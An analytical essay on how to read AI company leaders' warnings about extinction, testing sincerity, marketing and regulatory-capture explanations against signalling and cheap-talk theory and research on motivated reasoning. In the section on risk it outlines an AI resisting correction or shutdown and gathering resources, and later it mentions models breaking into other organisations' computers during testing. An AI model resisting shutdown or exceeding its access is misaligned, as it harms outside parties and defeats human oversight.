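# What the public statements of AI company founders reveal about their motives and about the role of safety in their decisions

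## What the leaders say and how their words are read

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say their technology could cure diseases and make everyone richer. Several also say it could kill everyone. They keep building it and raise enormous sums to build it faster. Axios observed in *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development. Other observers think the executives are simply frightened.

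The dispute is easier to follow if we separate leaders' beliefs, their motives, and the actual causes of their decisions. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. A chief executive could believe that AI may wipe out humanity, want mainly to beat a competitor, and delay a product because the company ran short of computer chips. Google co-founder Larry Page may believe AI is that dangerous without wanting to prevent the harm. According to Lovely (2024), in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, several independent sources report that Page thinks AI could kill everyone and does not much mind, having dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist".

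### The leaders and their companies

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are prominent examples.

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk provided much of the early money. Musk now has a competing company, xAI. Dario Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI before leaving with colleagues to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and he still runs the company, now called Google DeepMind.

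Three other executives matter mostly for comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, also a co-founder of DeepMind, heads Microsoft's AI business. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips do most of the world's AI training, so he profits when almost any AI company grows.

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing its concern about safety into its structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Its shares have been on the stock market since November 2026. Before first selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

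### Promises, warnings and explanations

The leaders often make sweeping promises. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said, "I think we're heading towards the best world ever." In October 2024, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay on how good life could become if AI goes well. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises every person a capable AI agent and expects science to be able to cure or prevent all diseases well before the end of the century.

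The warnings are just as sweeping, and some are older than the companies. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eight years later, after ChatGPT's release, he said on a podcast that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cites that remark alongside his other public warnings.

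Such remarks concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The argument for a rogue system goes in steps:

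- Developers cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do.
- Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and to gather resources, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise.
- Recursive self-improvement could make the system far more capable in a short time. This is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same faster.
- People who tried to correct or shut down the system might then find that it resisted them, and that it was better at planning than they were.

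The best-known warning is one sentence long. A US nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published it with a list of signatories on 30 May 2023, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among them. It also lists Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI; two co-founders of xAI; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Many academics signed as well, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang are not on the list.

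The sentence contains no probability or date and commits nobody to anything. It is close to cheap talk, a nonbinding statement with no downside for the speaker, which both sincere and insincere people can make. Signing may have had some downside, since few executives would enjoy comparing their product to nuclear war in front of customers and lawmakers, but nobody had to give up revenue to sign.

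Leaders also explain why AI should be built despite the risks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk". In November 2024 he wrote that it might reset the baseline of human wealth and well-being, and that "just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it". He has also argued that a lead of even a few months over China would be a profound advantage. Anthropic's stated strategy is a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. If somebody is going to build powerful AI regardless, the thinking goes, a careful company does more good by competing than by staying out. The same reasoning can justify raising money, because a company has to buy chips to stay at the frontier.

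By September 2026 the leaders had added a middle position. Altman endorsed "pacing", which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The same weekend, Amodei also called for a slowdown. His proposals included embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

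### The warnings as sincere concern

The most charitable interpretation is that the leaders mean what they say and act on it. Scott Alexander (2026) argues at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that their concern is sincere. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also notes that Amodei was worried before he had a company to promote. A record of a conversation from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, shows him debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that competing companies might let safety slide in an "arms race".

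Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off much of the public alarm of September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He also wrote that executives phrase their fears more mildly in the press. If Coxon is right, the public warnings understate what the leaders think.

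Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal was a costly signal, meaning that it is informative because an insincere person would lose more than they gained by it. It is much better evidence about Kokotajlo's motives than about Altman's.

Alexander's evidence from before the companies existed is good evidence of what the leaders believe, because someone with no AI company in 2013 could hardly have been trying to raise its share price. It is weaker evidence of what guides their decisions. By Alexander's own account, Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that pressed for safety, and it usually lost to a business faction around the company's president, Greg Brockman. So a senior person can be sincerely afraid and still lose most of the arguments inside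 the company.

### The warnings as marketing

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can raise alarm about a real danger and advertise the product at the same time. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing seems more powerful than technology that might end civilization. Customers can infer that software that strong can surely "handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", so his claim is about their effect and would hold even if every speaker were sincere.

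In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that if Musk, Altman and Amodei really feared their products, they would shut their companies down. He compares them to a fertilizer company that announces its product is a carcinogen that could kill millions, then keeps making it by the truckload. Nobody, he says, would take that announcement at face value. The analogy leaves out the leaders' main defence, which is that if one AI company closed, its rivals would carry on, whereas closing the only fertilizer company would get rid of the carcinogen. Whether closing an AI company made the world safer would depend on how much it had been speeding up the race and how much it had been restraining the others. It is still fair to ask, as Baker does, about the role of profit.

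Few heads of the largest technology companies warn that AI poses an existential risk, though one would expect them all to if fear sold AI. Lovely went through their public remarks in late 2024 and found that Musk was the only one in office who said so outright. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told an interviewer in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can match people across most intellectual tasks.) Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Huang, whose company's value had risen about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, compared AI to a microwave oven.

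Zuckerberg's private actions fit the same pattern. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg evidently regarded talk of doom as bad for business. Companies' advertising seems consistent with that view. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of empowerment and efficiency.

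The split was still there in 2026. Huang claimed that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people spreading such fears must have hidden reasons (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Only weeks before, he had advised AI labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, so Huang's reassurance is as open to questions about motive as the warnings he criticizes. Amodei, in turn, accused rival executives in November 2026 of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without building anything different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

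Defenders of the marketing theory can reasonably reply that different companies need different pitches. A reader suggested this in a comment under Lovely's essay, borrowing an example from a paper on open-source AI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lobbied to exempt open-source models from regulation, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release openly. Each argument suited the company that made it. Similarly, Meta wants billions of people to let an AI agent run their lives, so frightening the public would not help it, whereas a bank choosing an AI supplier might well prefer the one that worries the most. Fear could therefore be good marketing for a company that sells itself as careful, even if it would hurt other companies.

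This saves the theory by narrowing it, because the warnings would then mainly advertise Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, against their competitors, whereas Serazio says they advertise AI in general. A company that markets itself as careful should also warn more loudly as it has more to sell, but up to 2024 Altman and Amodei did roughly the opposite, sounding more cheerful as their companies grew. In September 2026, when both companies were considering or preparing a sale of shares, both men sounded more alarmed than they had for years. Someone determined to see marketing could explain both periods that way, which is a reason to be wary of the explanation.

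### The warnings as a way to shape regulation

Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to serve its own interests, for instance by burdening rivals. Alexander, who rejects the idea, calls it the most popular of the cynical stories. The story is that if AI is terribly dangerous, governments may trust only a few large, well-connected companies to make it and ban everyone else. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who then worked at Meta, was for years one of the loudest people accusing the industry of this. In Huang's version, the companies want fewer laws to apply to them. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said in September 2026.

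Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that AI executives talk up a future catastrophe. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control their own creations. He contrasts this new strategy with that of US cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to say that the evidence of harm was not yet good enough and that more research was needed. Other industries copied that defence for decades, and he points out that even the nuclear industry always played its risks down.

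Kayser-Bril's main example comes from Europe. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the Act. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than plotted this in a secret meeting.

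Swoboda and colleagues tested the part of this argument that concerns distraction. They broke it into the effects that talk of extinction would need to have, and looked for evidence of each:

- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry.
- **Executives dominating policy debates.** They do have a prominent voice, as executives in tobacco and energy had before them, and those industries got it while minimising their risks.
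- **Companies steering discussion toward the future.** The authors found limited evidence. They cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be an odd thing for a company trying to publicise danger.
- **Politicians neglecting present harms.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

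Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, so that worrying about extinction must leave less attention for bias. The organisers of the extinction statement seem not to have seen such a conflict. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that also deserved attention. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since money spent removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Overall, they judge the claims about distraction "largely unsupported".

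That verdict seems right for the United States up to 2024, where most of the paper's evidence comes from. It is less informative about Brussels, where Kayser-Bril's story takes place. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 call for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral source. It also examines effects rather than motives. An executive could have hoped that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers even if it did not.

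The story Alexander calls the most popular, that companies invite strict regulation to crush their rivals, has a more basic problem. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's 2024 bill to set binding safety rules for the largest models. They look more like an industry that wants to be left alone, which is compatible with Kayser-Bril's account.

### Sincere concern bent by self-interest

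Lovely does not think the leaders are lying, but he does not think they are free to say what they believe either. They cared about AI for years before it made money, expecting enormous benefits or enormous harm. Then their companies grew, and they acquired investors, lawyers and regulators. His main example is how Altman's statements changed between the 2015 blog post and the "best world ever" of 2023. Altman's September 2024 essay specified only one downside, disruption to the labour market. Lovely considers the fear of regulation the strongest of these pressures, but allows that the leaders may also have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed this privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him that hype and regulatory capture were not the main motives and that "usually it's quite a genuine concern."

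On this view, money makes the leaders talk less about danger, but the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks status made them talk about it more. In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, Newport (2026) accepts that scary claims attract investors, but calls this only "partly true". He puts more weight on the subculture that produced the companies, a community around San Francisco that had spent years discussing unlikely disasters, including superintelligent AI. When ChatGPT arrived, people who had been listing ways the world might end could see themselves as the heroes who would save it. Newport says of Altman and Amodei, "I don't think they were playing 4D chess," and thinks they talked like everyone they knew.

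Newport offers this as a personal theory and admits that it may be wrong. His forecast has not held up well. In May 2026 he saw the leaders backing away from apocalyptic talk under pressure from Wall Street, more sceptical journalists, and polls in which most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Most of his examples were about jobs, and Altman had softened his statements on that subject. But four months later Altman and Amodei were asking the whole industry to slow down. Either the commercial pressure was weaker than Newport supposed or something else outweighed it. The obvious candidate is what OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed in July, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

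This interpretation is the easiest to believe, because nearly everyone's sincere opinions bend a little toward their interests. It is also the hardest to test. The theory is informative only if it specifies which way a leader's interests pull at a given moment, and Lovely and Newport describe pulls in opposite directions.

### Competition as the deciding force

The leaders' motives may not matter much if a company that slows down loses its place to one that does not. A frightened chief executive and a cynical one would then release similar products at similar times. Amodei worried about this kind of arms race in 2017, and in September 2026 Senator Chris Murphy described the companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Lovely predicts that without regulation, competitive pressure will lead people to hand more and more decisions to autonomous systems.

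Few commentators say that motives are irrelevant. Zuckerberg comes closest to a full defence of the idea. He holds that each company should see to the safety of its own technology, as ABC News reports in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he argues in a passage quoted by Kitson (2026) in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, so labs have a "strong natural incentive" to build agents that do as their users ask. Legal liability would supply whatever further discipline is needed. On this view, the public can rely on executives' desire to keep customers and doesn't need them to be unusually virtuous.

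The argument works for harms that customers notice and can escape by switching products, such as an AI agent booking the wrong flights. It is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. The organisations affected by the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were not harmed by a product they had chosen, so switching to a competitor would not have protected them. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. Liability can cover such cases if the victim can identify the company and the company can pay, but it cannot cover extinction because no one would be left to sue.

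## What can be inferred from a public statement

People who argue about hypocrisy often answer one question, such as whether a leader believes a warning, and then assume they also know the leader's motive and what caused the company's decisions.

### Belief, motive and cause

A founder's belief that AI is dangerous does not by itself show that safety motivated a decision. Larry Page reportedly thinks AI could kill everyone and is not much troubled by it. In the accounts that Lovely collected for Obsolete, he regards superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution". Suppose those accounts are right, and suppose Google had postponed an AI model while Page ran the company. Someone who knew only that Page thought AI was deadly might wrongly attribute the delay to that belief, when he had no wish to prevent human extinction.

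Even a leader who wants to prevent the danger may not be acting on that wish in a given case. The usual test of cause is whether the company would have decided differently without the concern. This test can give an uncomfortable result when a model is both dangerous and unfinished. The company would have held the model back anyway, so the concern made no difference to the date, even if it was all that people discussed in the meeting.

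Sometimes it is unclear even what a leader claimed. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about the downsides of AI, and he answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The reporter then said in a voice-over that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely could not tell whether the reporter was paraphrasing Pichai or guessing.

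### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk, which a speaker can produce without giving anything up, can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why with the example of a company, Rayco, that is hiring a woman called Sally. Rayco has a demanding job, which needs high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits somebody of low ability, but only Sally knows her ability.

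Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she had the ability to do it and hate it if she didn't. Then Rayco can ask her, and she has no reason to lie, because a mistake by Rayco would also be bad for her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability. She will say her ability is high either way, so Rayco learns nothing by asking. Lying is equally easy in both cases, but her answer is informative only when her interests are close enough to Rayco's.

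In most real cases, the interests of speaker and listener partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows the true value of something and wants the listener to believe it is a little higher. If the listener subtracts the expected exaggeration, the speaker will add more, so precise claims stop being informative. Claims that give only a broad category can still be informative, because claiming the next category up may exaggerate more than the speaker wants.

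Suppose, as an invented example, that the danger of a new model is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The company's chief executive wants the public to think the danger is 0.1 higher than it is, because fear helps sales, and considers overshooting that target as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. Suppose the executive says "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public's best guess is then the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high".

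An executive who knows that the danger is 0.2 would like the public to believe 0.3. Saying "low" leads the public to believe 0.15, and saying "high" leads it to believe 0.65, which is much further from 0.3, so the executive truthfully says "low". At a danger of exactly 0.3, the executive would like the public to believe 0.4, which is midway between 0.15 and 0.65, so the dividing line between the two messages falls there. In general, the line falls at ½ − 2*b*, where *b* is the size of the exaggeration the speaker would like. Once *b* reaches ¼, no range of danger is left for "low" to cover, and the executive's statement conveys no information about the danger.

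This executive's alarm is vague, since it covers everything from 0.3 to 1, while the reassurance is fairly precise. If the executive instead wanted the danger to look 0.1 smaller, to keep regulators away, the line would move to 0.7 and the alarm would be the precise message. The same warning is therefore more informative when it comes from someone with a reason to understate the danger.

This model is hard to apply to Altman or Amodei because it assumes that listeners know the direction of the speaker's bias, and observers of AI companies disagree about that. Those who think public fear helps sell AI expect executives to exaggerate its risks, while those who think executives worry about regulation expect them to understate the risks.

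One response to executives' public statements is to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin show that this is always consistent with rational behaviour, because a speaker nobody listens to may as well talk at random, which gives people good reason not to listen. They call this outcome "babbling" and consider it absurd when people share a language and have some interests in common. In practice, they observe that people start from the normal meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

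A chief executive risks more by lying in some statements than in others. A remark about extinction on a podcast is close to what economists call cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty. The law raises the risk for some other statements. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) contrast two kinds of company disclosure. Outsiders can more or less verify an 8-K, the notice that a US listed company files after a major event, so economists may assume that managers won't lie in one. Earnings forecasts have legal protection (a "safe harbor"), which reduces the consequences of getting them wrong. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum.

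A company takes a relatively large legal risk if it misleads investors in a registration statement such as an S-1. But securities law mainly punishes companies for hiding risks from investors, and seldom for listing too many. A company can therefore include a frightening paragraph in a filing with little legal risk, while a reassuring one could lead to a lawsuit.

### What makes an act informative

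If a founder's words are not enough, observers can look for a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, which is narrower than the claim that anything expensive proves sincerity.

In his example some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell which are which. Workers can buy education. Each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only ½, since they find studying easier. Say that the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else:

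- A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Staying uneducated pays 1, so this worker doesn't study.
- A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. That beats 1, so this worker studies.

The employer now sees that educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more, although the education in the example taught nobody anything useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Every worker would study if the threshold were below 1, and none would if it were above 2, so in either case the employer would learn nothing about which workers are more productive.

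Education distinguishes the workers because it costs them different amounts. If it cost everybody 0.75, everybody would buy it, and it would be expensive and uninformative. For a frontier company, the equivalent might be holding back a finished model for three months. A worried company and an unworried one lose the same sales, but only the worried company values the extra time to make the model safer. It therefore loses less on balance, so the delay can signal concern. A company with plenty of money and a comfortable lead can also easily afford to wait, in which case the delay mostly shows that the company is rich.

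Spence built the model for job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty. He noted that for people who are more prominent in their markets, reputation partly takes the place of signalling costs. Chief executives are prominent and speak often, but reputation can keep them honest only about claims that somebody can check later. Altman's reputation would suffer somewhat if he promised a safety report by June and didn't produce it. It is hard to see how anybody could hold him accountable for a wrong estimate of the chance of extinction.

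CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as pledges whose maker will suffer a "political, reputational, or monetary" loss if it backs down. A company may give up nothing when it makes such a pledge. The pledge's credibility depends on who can enforce it. If a company writes, interprets and amends a policy by itself, little besides embarrassment deters it from breaking that policy.

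*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related concern of "fakeability", or how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also lists the concern that a signal's meaning can change over time, especially when incentives are perverse. If customers and recruits reward companies for publishing safety reports, companies with no interest in safety will publish them too.

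### How far a statement should move an observer

An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a public statement should change their view of a company's motives. Suppose they start with even odds that safety concern drives the company's decisions. This is like picking a company at random from 200, of which 100 are driven by safety concern. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

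| What the company does | Companies driven by concern that do it | Other companies that do it | Chance that concern drives a company that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns publicly | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% |
| Delays a product at a cost | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% |
| Delays when commercial reasons also favour it | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 55% |

Of the 170 companies that give the warning, 90 are driven by concern, so the warning raises the observer's estimate that a company is concerned only from 50% to 53%. The costly delay is far better evidence, since concern drives 60 of the 80 companies that delay, or 75%. If a shortage of chips would also make many unconcerned companies wait, concern drives only 60 of the 110 that delay, and the estimate falls to about 55%. The delay may cost as much money as before, but it now does little to distinguish concerned companies from unconcerned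 ones.

In the odds form of the rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. For the warning, that ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by about 3.2, slightly more than one costly delay would. But a leader's warnings are not independent, because anyone who had a reason to give one speech about extinction, sincere or not, probably has the same reason to give the next nine.

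Silence would be more informative than a warning here. Only 10 of the concerned companies and 20 of the others say nothing, so the chance that concern drives a silent company falls to 33%. People who agree on every fact could still reach very different estimates if they started from different ones. After seeing the costly delay, a sceptic who began at 10% should move only to 25%, while someone who began at 50% should move to 75%.

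Most arguments about AI leaders are really about the third column of the table, the probability that a company would do the same thing if it had no concern for safety, and nobody has measured that probability.

### Five checks and their weaknesses

Comparing what leaders say in public with what they say in private, where they have less to gain from sounding good, is mainly a way to check whether they believe what they say in public. But a founder writing privately to a donor, or to a researcher they hope to hire, is also trying to persuade. Lovely remarks that people this famous can expect their conversations to leak, so privacy means less to them. And the public sees only the private documents that a litigant or a leaker chose to release.

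Another check compares what a leader tells different audiences. In February 2023 an interviewer asked Satya Nadella of Microsoft about AI going wrong and wiping out humanity. Nadella said of runaway AI that "if it happens, it's a real problem", in an exchange that a reader quoted beneath Lovely's essay. Four months later he told *Wired* that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Both statements can be true, because a person can think that something would be a disaster and not expect it to happen. People also emphasise different things to different listeners without lying. The check is useful when the statements can't both be true, which is less common than critics suppose.

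Spence's model supports checking a statement by how much the company gave up to back it, but outsiders rarely know that amount. They can see that a company held back a model, but not how many customers were waiting for it or whether the company had enough chips to serve them. The company has a strong incentive to describe the sacrifice as large. The sacrifice may also have been an investment, because a company that gives up revenue this year to look trustworthy may expect to earn it back later from banks and governments.

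A warning also deserves more weight if the leader gave it before there was anything to sell, or when it was bad for business. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Lovely would bet that what the founders said a decade ago is close to what they thought then.

The timing of a statement is much less helpful when a leader has interests on both sides, and it cannot show whether a leader who says something new has really changed his mind. In 2024, Eric Schmidt said that the United States was "two or three years" ahead of China in AI, then about six months later said that it was falling behind. A reader might suspect that his close ties to the American national security establishment explain the switch, but he might also have learned that Chinese AI was better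 than he had thought.

The last check is to compare what the company did with what it would have done if safety had not been a concern. This is the only check aimed directly at cause. The evidence could be an earlier release schedule, or the behaviour of a rival in the same commercial position with less interest in safety. But there are only a handful of frontier companies, and they watch one another closely. If one company delays and a rival releases, the rival may be reacting to the delay, so its release is a poor guide to what would have happened without the delay. Insiders can describe the plan the company dropped, but they are reconstructing events in which they took part, often after a quarrel.

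### Why leaders may not know their own reasons

These checks treat the leader as someone who knows the truth and may be hiding it, but a good deal of psychological research suggests that people are often wrong about why they did something.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everybody denied that it had mattered.

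Another of their studies is closer to a founder's situation in an interview. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pairs raised the average rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they left out the influence of the word pairs.

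Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Their explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be obvious. If they are right, a founder asked why a product was late will say "safety" if that seems a plausible reason. The answer may be accurate, but the founder could give it just as sincerely if the real reason was a competitor's launch date.

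The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than those people's. Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article "mixed", because it was widely cited but no research programme was continuing the work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stockings study misidentifies what introspection should examine. Choosing between identical stockings is also not much like deciding over several months, with memos and meetings, whether to release a model. A founder, unlike an outsider, remembers those meetings. The research gives more reason to doubt a leader's account of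 what tipped a decision than their account of what people discussed.

Wanting a conclusion can also change how people reason toward it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of many experiments, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that would support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university remembers their good marks. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that with a different goal they could have argued the opposite. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from other researchers.

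In *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men*, the journalist Leslie (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere and reaches his positions by careful thought. But that thought has led Amodei to conclude that he has a moral duty to build an enormously valuable company that may become more powerful than governments. Leslie says this "smells funny", because one would normally expect doing good and getting rich to conflict at least some of the time.

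The conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, but it can still be correct. If powerful AI is coming regardless, and if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, an unbiased person might also want Anthropic to win. Leslie's observation is a reason to look at decisions where safety and profit favored different choices. He mentions one possible example, the decision to hold back Claude in 2022, and attributes it to good intentions.

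Kunda also stresses that people give up a belief they like when they can no longer construct a reasonable case for it. In several of the experiments she reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. By analogy, an outside reviewer might improve a company's reasoning if involved from the start of a release decision, but one who arrives at the end may get a well-constructed defence of what the company had already decided.

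In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940) proposed, more radically, that observers stop treating talk about motives as a report of the speaker's inner state. He wanted them to study its effect on other people, who take it as a sign of what the speaker will do next. For Mills, a motive is a justification that people offer for themselves or assign to others, and which justifications are acceptable depends on the time and the audience. An AI executive might explain the same data centre to investors as growth, to senators as a way to beat China, and to researchers as a way to keep the most advanced AI under the control of careful people. On Mills's view, it would be a mistake to ask which of these is the real motive.

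That goes too far if the aim is to predict what the executive will do when growth and care conflict. It also makes motives depend heavily on a person's position, which *Reexamining Mills on Motive* criticises, arguing that the words people use about their motives are also connected to their character. Zuckerberg and Amodei both run frontier AI companies, yet they talk about danger quite differently. Still, Mills explains why a statement can be worth recording even if nobody can establish whether it was sincere. When a leader gives safety as the reason for one decision, employees and critics can cite that reason when they argue about the next.

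### What happened after 181 chief executives made a promise

In another case, researchers could compare executives' words with extensive data about conduct. The Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, had held since 1997 that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement promising to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well. Signing it required no sacrifice, much like signing the 2023 warning about extinction.

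Bebchuk and Tallarita (ProMarket, 2022) examined more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's statement. Almost 100 of the companies updated their governance guidelines afterward, but almost none changed how they described their purpose. The most damaging evidence came from comparing the public statement with what companies told their shareholders. Shareholders at 27 of the companies made proposals about carrying out the statement. Every company opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing did not require any change in how they treated anyone. Fortune (2021) reported that the Business Roundtable took "strong exception" to the research and its methods. Governance documents are also limited evidence of conduct, because a company could start treating its workers better without amending its bylaws.

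*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares the legal records of 141 signatories with those of 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability, growth and several other respects. It counts penalties for breaking federal law in 2018, before the statement, and in 2020, after it. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. The overall gap did not shrink after the companies signed, and the result held when the researchers used two years before and two years after the statement to reduce the effect of the pandemic.

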